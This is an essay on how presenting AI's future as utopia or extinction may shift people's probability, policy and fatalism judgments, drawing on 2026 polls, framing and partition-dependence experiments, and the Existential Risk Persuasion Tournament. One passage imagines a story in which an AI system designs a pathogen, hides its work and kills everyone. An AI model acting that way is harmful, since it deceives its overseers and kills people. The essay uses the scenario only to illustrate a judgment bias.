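# Does Framing AI Outcomes as Utopia or Extinction Distort Risk Judgments?

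## The two-outcome framing and what would count as distortion

Public discussion of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often presents two possible outcomes, one in which machines more capable than people eliminate disease and poverty and one in which they cause human extinction. Two-outcome framing means presenting the future of AI as either extremely good or extremely bad, with little or nothing in between. In psychology and communication research, "framing" refers to how a speaker presents a matter to an audience. The bad outcome falls under existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

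The two-outcome framing could affect how likely people think catastrophe is, which policies they want, and whether they think anyone can change the outcome. Such an effect is a distortion if it comes from the presentation and the information presented does not justify it. Influencing people's judgments is not objectionable in itself, since people write messages to change minds.

### The two endings in public statements

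On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, brought the extinction outcome to a wide public with a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. The organisers kept it short on purpose. In a preamble that appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might "open up discussion".

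In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct, that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate allows an almost 90% chance that this does not happen, and the outcomes in which humans survive need not be utopian.

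The same companies often describe the utopian outcome too. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence could elevate humanity by "increasing abundance", speeding up the economy and aiding scientific discovery. Three months later he signed the extinction statement.

Each of these texts dwells mainly on one ending. Audiences encounter the two-outcome framing when a headline, an interview or one speaker's separate remarks put the two endings side by side. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects to this "binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption" and argues that it suits the companies. That argument concerns motive and leaves open how the framing affects audiences. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas,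 2024) argues against a different binary that is sometimes confused with this one, the stereotype that researchers form one camp worried about present harms and another worried about extinction.

### How many Americans accept the dark ending

Pollsters asked Americans at least five versions of the extinction question in 2026. In late spring, YouGov (2026) asked whether people agreed with a line adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, without naming him. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the same weeks. Three more polls followed Coxon's resignation. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*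 (2026) came out on 30 September. Ipsos then surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post, and ABC News reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 29 May to 1 June | Agree that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence | 22% (50% disagree) |
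| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico and Public First, via SmarterArticles | 13 to 15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% (26% moderate, 20% significant, 17% almost certain) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
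| ABC News | 9 to 13 October | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

The question wording differs from row to row, which alone can change answers substantially. Respondents did not give numerical estimates, so the answers don't measure perceived probability, the numerical chance a person assigns to an outcome. They are closer to perceived risk, a broader rating of how dangerous something is that combines likelihood, severity and feeling. A person can be very concerned about an event she thinks has a one in a thousand chance of happening, so the 73% figure does not measure how many people expect to die.

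The October figure of 33% is the newest, and its sampling is good. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared only surveys that draw respondents at random, and he counts Ipsos and Quinnipiac among the pollsters that do so. In the Ipsos poll, fewer people rated extinction a "high risk" than any other danger listed; 73% gave that rating to AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% to the loss of many jobs. Among Democrats, 40% rated extinction a high risk, compared with 24% of Republicans. The gap was narrower in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

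SmarterArticles claims that the September warnings changed public belief, but the evidence is weak. A YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025 found 53% calling it likely that AI would destroy humanity, ten points below the Politico figure, but the two pollsters asked different questions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in its latest survey, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives may have heard different messages or weighed the same ones differently, and the trends alone don't show which explanation is right.

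### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Equivalence framing gives the same information in different words or formats. Hubinger could have made the same claim by writing that humanity has less than a 90% chance of getting through the next decade without AI killing everyone. In the best-known experiment of this type, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the safe programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when they described it as letting 400 people die.

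Emphasis framing means choosing which true considerations to stress, so that audiences receive different information. An article about AI and new medicines and an article about AI and biological weapons may both be accurate, and their readers will reasonably come away with different beliefs. Two-outcome framing is mostly emphasis framing, because a speaker who names only extinction and abundance leaves out mass unemployment, uneven prosperity, and a grave but contained accident, among other outcomes. Speakers can be open about their choice of emphasis. In their announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers of the 2023 sentence said they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that the public treats as fit for discussion.

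### Three tests for distortion

A same-information test compares answers to two presentations with identical content. If the answers differ by more than chance, the presentation caused the difference and at least one set of answers is distorted. Tversky and Kahneman's students fail this test. The test does not show which set is distorted, and it works only if the content really is identical. A listener might infer that someone who talks of "a 90% chance of survival" is calmer than someone who talks of "a 10% chance of extinction", and then the choice of words is itself evidence. The test cannot be used to judge emphasis framing, because the two audiences know different things.

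A contradiction test checks whether one person's probability estimates are consistent with each other. A framing fails the test if people who saw it contradict themselves more often than similar people who did not. If outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 100%. Someone who gives extinction 40%, utopia 50% and everything between them 30% has a total of 120%. Extinction within a decade also cannot be more likely than extinction within a century. The test requires no knowledge of AI, so it suits a question whose answer nobody can yet check, but it catches only strict logical conflict. Suppose someone puts extinction at 10% for the coming decade and 15% for the coming century. If the danger were the same in every decade, the chance over the century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The two answers conflict only if the person believes the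 danger is constant, and they may well think it is greatest in the next ten years. The polls in the table do not contradict each other in this sense, because different people answered them.

A benchmark test checks whether a message moves people's answers towards the best available estimate or away from it. For road deaths, that estimate can rest on a long record. Extinction by AI has no such record, and specialists disagree about its likelihood; Hubinger's estimate is one person's opinion. Opinion polls cannot supply the missing benchmark, as Josh Marshall remarked about the Politico figures in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. The test works better on related questions that do have answers, such as what Hubinger wrote or what share of specialists agree with him. A reader who finishes his post believing that he called extinction almost certain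 has moved away from what he wrote, which anyone can look up.

### When a message rightly changes a mind

Consider a woman who has never heard that AI researchers worry about extinction. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious and an 80% chance that it is slight. She would put the probability of extinction within a decade at 10% if the danger is serious and 0.5% if it is slight. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4%.

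She now learns about the 2023 signatories and about Hubinger's reply. She thinks there is an 80% chance that specialists would speak up like this if the danger were serious and a 20% chance if it were slight, so the news is four times as likely in the serious case. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies her odds of 1 to 4 by four and makes them even. Her estimate becomes 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 5.25%. This is more than double her earlier estimate, but it isn't distorted, because she gave the evidence in the message its proper weight.

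Someone who distrusts the speakers should revise their estimate less. Landymore reports that 26% of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt. If the woman believed there was a 60% chance that specialists would issue a warning even when the danger was slight, her odds would rise only to 1 to 3 and her estimate to about 2.9%.

She can also give the same facts too much weight. If she reads ten articles about Hubinger's post and revises her estimate after each one as though another expert had spoken, she counts one piece of evidence ten times. When she reads that "experts are worried," she may also conclude that all experts are. The signatories chose to sign, and the Center for AI Safety noted that leaders from Meta had not.

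### Why probability, policy and fatalism need separate measures

A rough model shows how the three judgments can diverge. A person has reason to favour a policy when p × r × L > C, where p is the chance of catastrophe, r the share of that chance the policy would remove, L how bad the catastrophe would be, and C the policy's cost. Efficacy, the belief that a proposed action would work and that people can carry it out, corresponds to r. Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do can change an outcome, so a fatalist puts r at zero for every policy and has no reason to support a pause even if p is 90%. Someone who puts p at only 1% may have reason to support a pause if r is above zero and L is large enough.

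Suppose Daniel puts the probability of extinction by AI at 60% but opposes a pause because he is sure that rival countries would carry on and the result would be the same. Ruth puts it at 2% but wants a pause because she considers even that an outrageous gamble and thinks governments could enforce one. A survey with only a probability question would make Daniel look like the more alarmed of the two, and anyone who used it to infer their views on a pause would get both wrong.

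Actual poll answers differ in similar ways. In Jain's poll, 27% called extinction likely, yet only 6% named AI among their two top issues, a measure of salience, or how highly an issue ranks among the problems people care about. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about human survival, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same preference for slowing over stopping. People can also believe that a technology will arrive and that rules can shape it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable, but that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe.

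Commentators easily confuse these judgments. Landymore describes the 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity as fatalistic. But the question measured how likely they thought destruction was, not whether they thought anyone could prevent it. Some of them may be among the 48% in the same poll who backed a pause.

### Survey experiments and scales

Researchers can test whether a message changes opinion with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to groups, show each group a different text, and then ask everyone the same questions. In the American survey behind *Appendix B*, a questionnaire from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), every respondent had an equal probability of being assigned to each experimental group. Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and prior views, apart from chance differences, so a gap in their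 answers larger than chance would explain suggests that the text caused it.

The control group reads nothing, or a neutral text of similar length. Neither control isolates the effect of leaving out intermediate outcomes, because a text about extinction and abundance differs from a neutral text, such as one about gardening, in subject as well as structure. To isolate that effect, a researcher needs another group that reads about the same two endings and several futures in between. Even then, the groups have different information, so the researcher needs a contradiction or benchmark test to determine whether the shift in judgments is a distortion.

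Effect size measures how large a difference is. Suppose 500 people read the two-outcome text and give extinction an average chance of 24%, while 500 control readers give it an average of 20%, and individual answers in each group have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points. The 4-point difference is then 4/20 = 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is 20 × √(2/500), or about 1.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points. The effect is probably real but modest, and a report that only calls it "significant" leaves out its size.

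Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. Without it, researchers can measure many outcomes and report only those that show an effect. A researcher who tests twenty independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one apparent effect even if the message has none.

Some judgments, such as fatalism, are hard to capture with one question, so researchers use a psychometric scale. Respondents rate a set of statements, say from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings, which cancels some of the noise in single answers. A fatalism scale might include "Nothing governments do will change how AI turns out" and "People like me can only wait and see". Reliability is how consistent the answers are across items, and it is often reported as Cronbach's alpha. For k items with equal spread and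 an average correlation c, alpha equals kc / (1 + (k − 1)c), so four items that correlate at 0.5 reach 0.8, a level most researchers accept. Validity is a separate question of whether the scale measures what it is meant to measure. Adding the item "AI will probably end humanity" might raise alpha if worried people also tend to be resigned, but it would make the scale less valid, because the item measures how likely people think extinction is rather than how fatalistic they are.

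## How a list of two outcomes shifts probability judgments

Anyone who asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction either names the other possible outcomes or leaves people to imagine them. A journalist might name utopia as the only alternative, while a pollster might list five futures. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how the alternatives listed in a question change people's probability estimates, though mostly with questions about the weather, share prices and cars that won't start.

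### Support theory

Thirteen years after the disease experiment, Tversky returned to the way descriptions affect judgment. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. A person who judges description A against description B considers how much evidence comes to mind for each, which is its support, s. Her probability for A is A's share of the total:

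P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support depends on wording. Replacing a broad description with a list of its parts, called unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind. Unpacking A therefore raises the judged probability of A, and unpacking B lowers it.

Suppose a reader's support is 1 for "AI causes human extinction" and 9 for "AI does not cause human extinction". She puts the chance of extinction at 1/10, or 10%. A pollster could change her estimate without teaching her anything new about AI. Unpacking the second description into abundance, uneven prosperity, mass unemployment and a grave but contained accident might raise her support for it to 19, which would lower her estimate to 1/20, or 5%. Unpacking extinction instead into an engineered pandemic, a war between automated armies and a takeover by machines might raise her support for it to 3, which would raise her estimate to 3/12,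 or 25%.

Now suppose a speaker offers utopia as the only alternative, and her support for utopia is 2. Extinction then gets a probability of 1/3, or 33%. That is a sound estimate of how likely extinction is if the future must be one or the other. If she treats 33% as the overall chance of extinction, however, her judgment is distorted because she has left out every future in between.

When people judge three or more possibilities separately, their answers tend to add up to more than 100%. *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey about estimating the chances of different diagnoses, reports this for all three of its patient cases, in which respondents gave probabilities to diagnosis A, diagnosis B and "other". The excess grew when the researchers split "other" into a longer list.

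Naming more outcomes does not always change the probabilities people give. In one experiment from Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), people judged the chance that a business school other than Wharton would top *Business Week*'s next ranking. According to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb's chapter in *Experimental Business Research* (2005), their answers were no higher when the question listed the alternatives as Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another school. The total did rise when people had to give each alternative its own probability. So an article that briefly mentions a few futures between utopia and extinction may do little to lower the probability its readers give to extinction. A survey that asks for a probability for each of those futures would probably lower it more.

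Giving people the numbers can even reverse the effect. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, people who saw several probabilities for an outcome judged it less likely than people who saw one total, and most of those who saw several did not know the total. Splitting a 10% risk of extinction into four smaller risks could therefore make it seem smaller.

### Partition dependence

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as a dead battery, the ignition system and "all other causes". For other participants they removed some branches, so those causes fell under "all other causes". The probability of "all other causes" should have risen by the amount the first group gave the removed branches, but it rose by less, and the rest went to the remaining branches.

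The two-outcome framing similarly leaves out other possible futures, such as mass unemployment or uneven prosperity. If people respond to it as they did to the car diagram, they will shift some of the probability they would have given those futures to extinction and some to utopia.

The usual explanation was that people forget causes they cannot see. Fox and his collaborators argued for a second explanation, that people start by giving every possibility on the list an equal probability, 1/n for n possibilities, and then adjust too little for what they know. This starting point is called the ignorance prior, and it depends on how someone has divided up the possibilities.

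A single phrase can change how people divide up the possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some University of Chicago undergraduates for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. That wording suggests two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, and the median answer was 30%. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, and the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The seven-day wording does not always lower answers. When they asked about the hottest day falling on a weekday, where an equal share is five in seven, the seven-day wording produced a higher mean than the two-outcome wording, 72% against 61%.

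Expertise does not remove the effect. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to estimate probabilities, how likely it was that the society's membership in five years would fall in each of five ranges. For half of them, "more than 1,000" was one of the five ranges, and its median probability was 12%. For the rest, four of the five ranges were above 1,000, and those four together received 27%.

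Knowledge of the particular subject does weaken the effect. In another of their experiments, business students estimated where two stock indices would stand at the end of the year. For each index, students saw four ranges, with "4,000 or below" either listed as one range or split into three. They knew the American NASDAQ fairly well, with a median self-rating of 7 out of 10, and gave that outcome a 25% chance when it was one range and 50% when it was three. They rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 and gave 25% and 75%, which is what someone with no information except the list would write.

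The effect also persists when money is at stake. In a 2013 study by Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Fox and Thomas Langer, 192 people traded bets on financial, sporting and weather events, so each bet's price served as a group estimate of the event's probability. The Journalist's Resource's *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* gives the prices for the temperature in Münster. A bet on 20 to 23.9 degrees traded at 0.354 and a bet on a higher temperature at 0.496, for a total of 0.85. A single bet on anything above 20 degrees traded at 0.707.

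The best check on the wording experiments is *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), which repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans online. On the Sunday question the medians were 24% and 15%, a smaller gap than in the original, and the effect was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with about 0.55 implied by the original studies. Another question described K.T., one of 100 applicants to a company that would hire 10. The median was 70% with the wording that suggested two possibilities and 50% with the wording that suggested ten. However, the replication found no reliable difference in estimates of the chance that IBM would be the day's best performer among 30 large stocks. The wording also did not change how many people would bet on IBM instead of taking a sure $10. The shares were 21% and 24%, whereas the original study had found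 23% and 11%.

Ding and Feldman called this a mostly successful replication, by a criterion they had to complete after seeing the data. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, lists the outcome as mixed. Either description fits, because the effect on stated probabilities looks real, though smaller than the 2003 studies suggested, and the evidence that it carries over into choices is poor. In three experiments with 300 people, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2017) also did not find that arranging sweets in different bowls changed which ones people picked.

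### How large the pull could be

A simple formula captures the idea of equal shares followed by too little adjustment:

P = w(1/n) + (1 − w)b

Here n is the number of listed outcomes, b is the probability the person would give to one of them if the list had no influence, and w is how strongly the list pulls her towards equal probabilities. At w = 0 she ignores the list, and at w = 1 she gives every outcome the same probability. Clemen and Ulu tested a model of this form in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) and found experimental support for it. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016), Prava, Clemen and colleagues added terms for how people's answers to earlier questions carry over into later ones.

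The medians above give a rough estimate of w. When an event covers k of the n listed outcomes, its equal share is k/n. To estimate w, we divide the gap between the two groups' median answers by the gap between their equal shares. For the decision analysts, w is about (27 − 12)/(80 − 20), or 0.25.

| Question | Equal shares | Median answers | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday the hottest day, Chicago students (Fox and Rottenstreich) | 14% and 50% | 15% and 30% | 0.42 |
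| Sunday the hottest day, Americans online (Ding and Feldman) | 14% and 50% | 15% and 24% | 0.25 |
| Society to exceed 1,000 members, decision analysts (Fox and Clemen) | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below, business students (Fox and Clemen) | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 0.50 |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below, business students (Fox and Clemen) | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 1.00 |

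These values assume that w and b are the same in both groups, which is only approximately true of medians.

Suppose a respondent would put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% without seeing a list, and assume for illustration that w is 0.6. If a survey lists two outcomes, extinction and a good future, and she reads the second broadly enough to cover everything else, her answer is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%. With five outcomes, her answer is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. The decision analysts' value of 0.25 would give 16% and 9%, and the Jakarta value of 1 would give 50% and 20%.

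The answers to the two lists differ by w(1/2 − 1/5), which does not depend on b, the person's own belief. When w is 0.6, going from five outcomes to two adds 18 points to everybody's answer. But the two-item list can put an answer above or below the person's own belief. Daniel, who puts extinction at 60%, would answer 54%. Ruth, who puts it at 2%, would answer 31%, about fifteen times her own estimate. The list pulls both of them towards 50%, so a pollster would see much less disagreement than there is.

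A poll that asks only about extinction already invites a two-way split, since extinction either happens or doesn't. Someone who has just read a newspaper article about utopia and extinction may therefore give the same answer as someone who has read nothing. In that case, most of the difference in answers would come from asking about several futures instead of one. People also divide the possibilities in their own ways. In Ding and Feldman's replication, 34% of those who saw the two-possibility wording about Sunday still answered close to one in seven.

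### When the list is itself evidence

Speakers can hint at what they believe through the outcomes they list, just as they can through their choice of words. If the head of an AI laboratory names only extinction and abundance, a listener may reasonably infer that the speaker has thought about other futures and considers them unlikely.

Fox and Clemen tried to remove such hints. They had the business students use the last digit of their telephone number to choose a version of the stock question, then write the name of each index above its list of ranges. The students could see that nobody had picked the ranges to suit the index, but the effect still appeared. Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Lieb asked people to divide college financial aid among families in different income brackets, and told them that the brackets were arbitrary and that 0% was an acceptable answer. Families with incomes up to $75,000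 received 96% of the money on average when five of the six brackets covered them, and 48% when one bracket did. Hints don't easily explain this result, although the experiment concerned money rather than probability.

So arbitrary lists can distort judgment. But speakers who talk about utopia and extinction have chosen those outcomes on purpose, and part of any shift in their listeners' judgments may be a fair response to what that choice reveals about the speakers' views.

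### Detailed and easily imagined scenarios

Besides limiting the number of outcomes, speakers describe some in far more detail than others. Detail can make an event seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event cannot be more probable, because it includes the first. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman published this in 1983 as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together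 to be more probable than one of them alone. In their better-known example, 85% of students judged that Linda, a fictional woman with a history of political activism, was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

Readers may find a story in which an AI system designs a pathogen, hides its work and kills everyone easier to believe than the bare statement that AI will cause human extinction. The story is less probable than extinction by AI in general, but it supplies a cause. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement contains no such detail, so it cannot have influenced readers in this way.

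Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of these so-called errors do not violate probability theory. If probability means long-run frequency, it does not apply to single cases such as Linda's occupation or the future of humanity. He also cited a study by Klaus Fiedler in which the share of people who made the error about Linda fell from 91% to 22% when the question asked how many of 100 such women fitted each description.

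But asking for counts does not always help. *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) describes an experiment in which people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. They gave a higher number for the "ing" words, even though every such word has "n" in that position. According to the paper, people judge probability by recalling examples, and a more specific cue gives them a better place to start. Nobody can recall past extinctions of humanity, so fiction and published scenarios may supply many of the examples people use to judge that risk.

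Imagining an outcome may also make it seem more likely, even without added detail. John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Ford win more likely than did people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues found an exception in 1985. They asked students to imagine catching a disease with either familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, or symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease raised its judged likelihood when the symptoms were familiar and lowered it when they were hard to picture. Imagining extinction by AI might have either effect. A pandemic is easy to picture, but a reader who tries and fails to imagine how software could kill everyone may come away less worried.

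Studies of how stories affect risk judgments are also hard to combine. *The narrative bias revisited* notes that some measure subjective probability while others measure perceived risk or people's decisions. A story that makes a danger feel worse without changing the probability people assign to it would count as an effect in some studies but not in others.

### Severity

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether people judge an outcome more probable when it is worse. They varied how bad an event would be and showed its objective chance to participants, who therefore did not have to rely on memory or imagination. Participants gave higher probabilities when the consequences were extremely bad than when they were close to neutral. The events were ones that someone could influence.

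People may report a higher number for a deadly risk to be on the safe side, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. If so, their answer is a cautious recommendation, and their underlying belief has not changed. This explanation also suggests that the effect should be weaker among fatalists, who see no use in a cautious estimate. Harris and colleagues did not conclude that fear distorts people's estimates.

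Extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be, and unlike in the experiment, people aren't shown the probability, so they have more room to raise their estimates because of the severity. Considering severity is reasonable when rating perceived risk, but if people add a safety margin when a pollster asks for a percentage, the poll will overstate how likely they think extinction is.

### How to test the effect on AI forecasts

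The experiments above concern weather, stock indices, diseases and diplomatic relations, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Some of the evidence supports it, since most people have no record of similar events to consult, which makes AI more like the Jakarta index than the NASDAQ. However, the result for the IBM question failed to replicate, and some people hold firm views about AI that a list may not change.

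A direct test would give every participant the same short text describing five futures: extinction, a grave but contained accident, mass unemployment, uneven prosperity and near-utopia. Researchers would then randomly give each participant one of three answer sheets. The first would ask for the probabilities of extinction and "any other future". The second would add near-utopia as a separate outcome. The third would list all five futures, plus "none of these" only if the researchers thought the five did not cover everything. Each participant's answers would have to add up to 100%. Extinction means the same thing on every sheet and everyone has the same information, so a difference between the groups' extinction estimates would be a distortion by the same-information test. With b at 5% and w at 0.6, the formula gives extinction estimates of 32%, 22% and 14% for lists of two, three and five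 outcomes.

About 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, the size found in the replication of the Sunday question. The instructions should say that a computer picked the answer sheet at random, so that nobody reads the list as expert opinion. The extinction question should come first, because Ding and Feldman saw a hint of the IBM effect only among people who answered that question before the others. All three groups should answer in percentages, because the answer format can shift estimates far more than any list of outcomes would. In the public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, changing the format moved the typical estimate of extinction from a few per cent to less than one in a million.

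The researchers could ask participants how much they know about AI, to test whether the pull weakens with knowledge, as it did for the stock indices. They could then estimate w for AI directly. If the three averages were equal, w would be close to zero, and any effect of the two-outcome framing would have to come from detail, severity or the hints that speakers give.

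## How question wording changes the stated chance of extinction

In the public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people gave two estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and one was about 600,000 times the other. Between the two questions, the researchers changed the answer format and listed some other events for comparison, but gave no new information about AI.

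### The tournament and its public survey

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years). Participants first made forecasts privately and then debated them in teams, with cash prizes for the most useful explanations. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

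AI experts and superforecasters differed most over AI. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger said that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially influenced the other.

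The institute also recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and asked them for percentages. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them ten events of known probability. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning during their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time respondents gave their estimates by filling in X in "1-in-X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

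The estimated chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The estimate for all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

The ratio between the two answers hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes on the percentage scale and 50% in the 1-in-X format. People seem to have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers, even though their estimates of its probability changed greatly with the format.

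### What caused the drop

The survey doesn't show which change lowered the estimates, because when respondents wrote odds instead of percentages, they also saw the reference events and were answering for a second time.

People mostly hear odds such as "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries, and percentages in connection with elections or rain, so the 1-in-X format may suggest that the researcher expects a tiny number. A percentage scale may push people towards whole numbers, such as 1%, but they can still answer with something lower. On that scale, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2030 was 0.001%.

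The examples probably mattered too. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute repeated the exercise without the least likely events, several respondents chose the lowest probability among the remaining examples. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". If so, their answers depended on which examples the researchers had listed. Asking the question again could also have changed the answers, since a person might infer that her first answer was wrong.

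To separate these causes, researchers could randomly divide 912 new respondents into four groups of 228. Each person would answer once, two groups in percentages and two in odds, and one group of each pair would see the reference events. A gap between the percentage and odds groups would be a distortion by the same-information test, because 2% and 1 in 50 are the same claim. The effect of the reference events is harder to judge, because they contain no information about AI but teach people what very small probabilities look like.

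Karger gave some reasons to think such teaching helps. He asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. He also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction by AI and put the chance at about 15%. But unlike deaths from bee stings, extinction has no yearly record to check an estimate against. Khan's remark shows that the same number can sound high to one person and low to another, but it doesn't show which number is right.

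### Would experts be as affected?

Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected them to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If experts' estimates fell by four orders of magnitude instead of six, their 3% would become 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000.

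The employee's argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. Knowing a subject weakens partition dependence, the tendency to assign more nearly equal probabilities to the listed outcomes, but doesn't remove it.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, noted that people often treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Asking about a risk can therefore inflate the estimate. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to score their estimates in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. It also proposed asking only for comparisons, such as whether a risk is greater than that of being struck by lightning.

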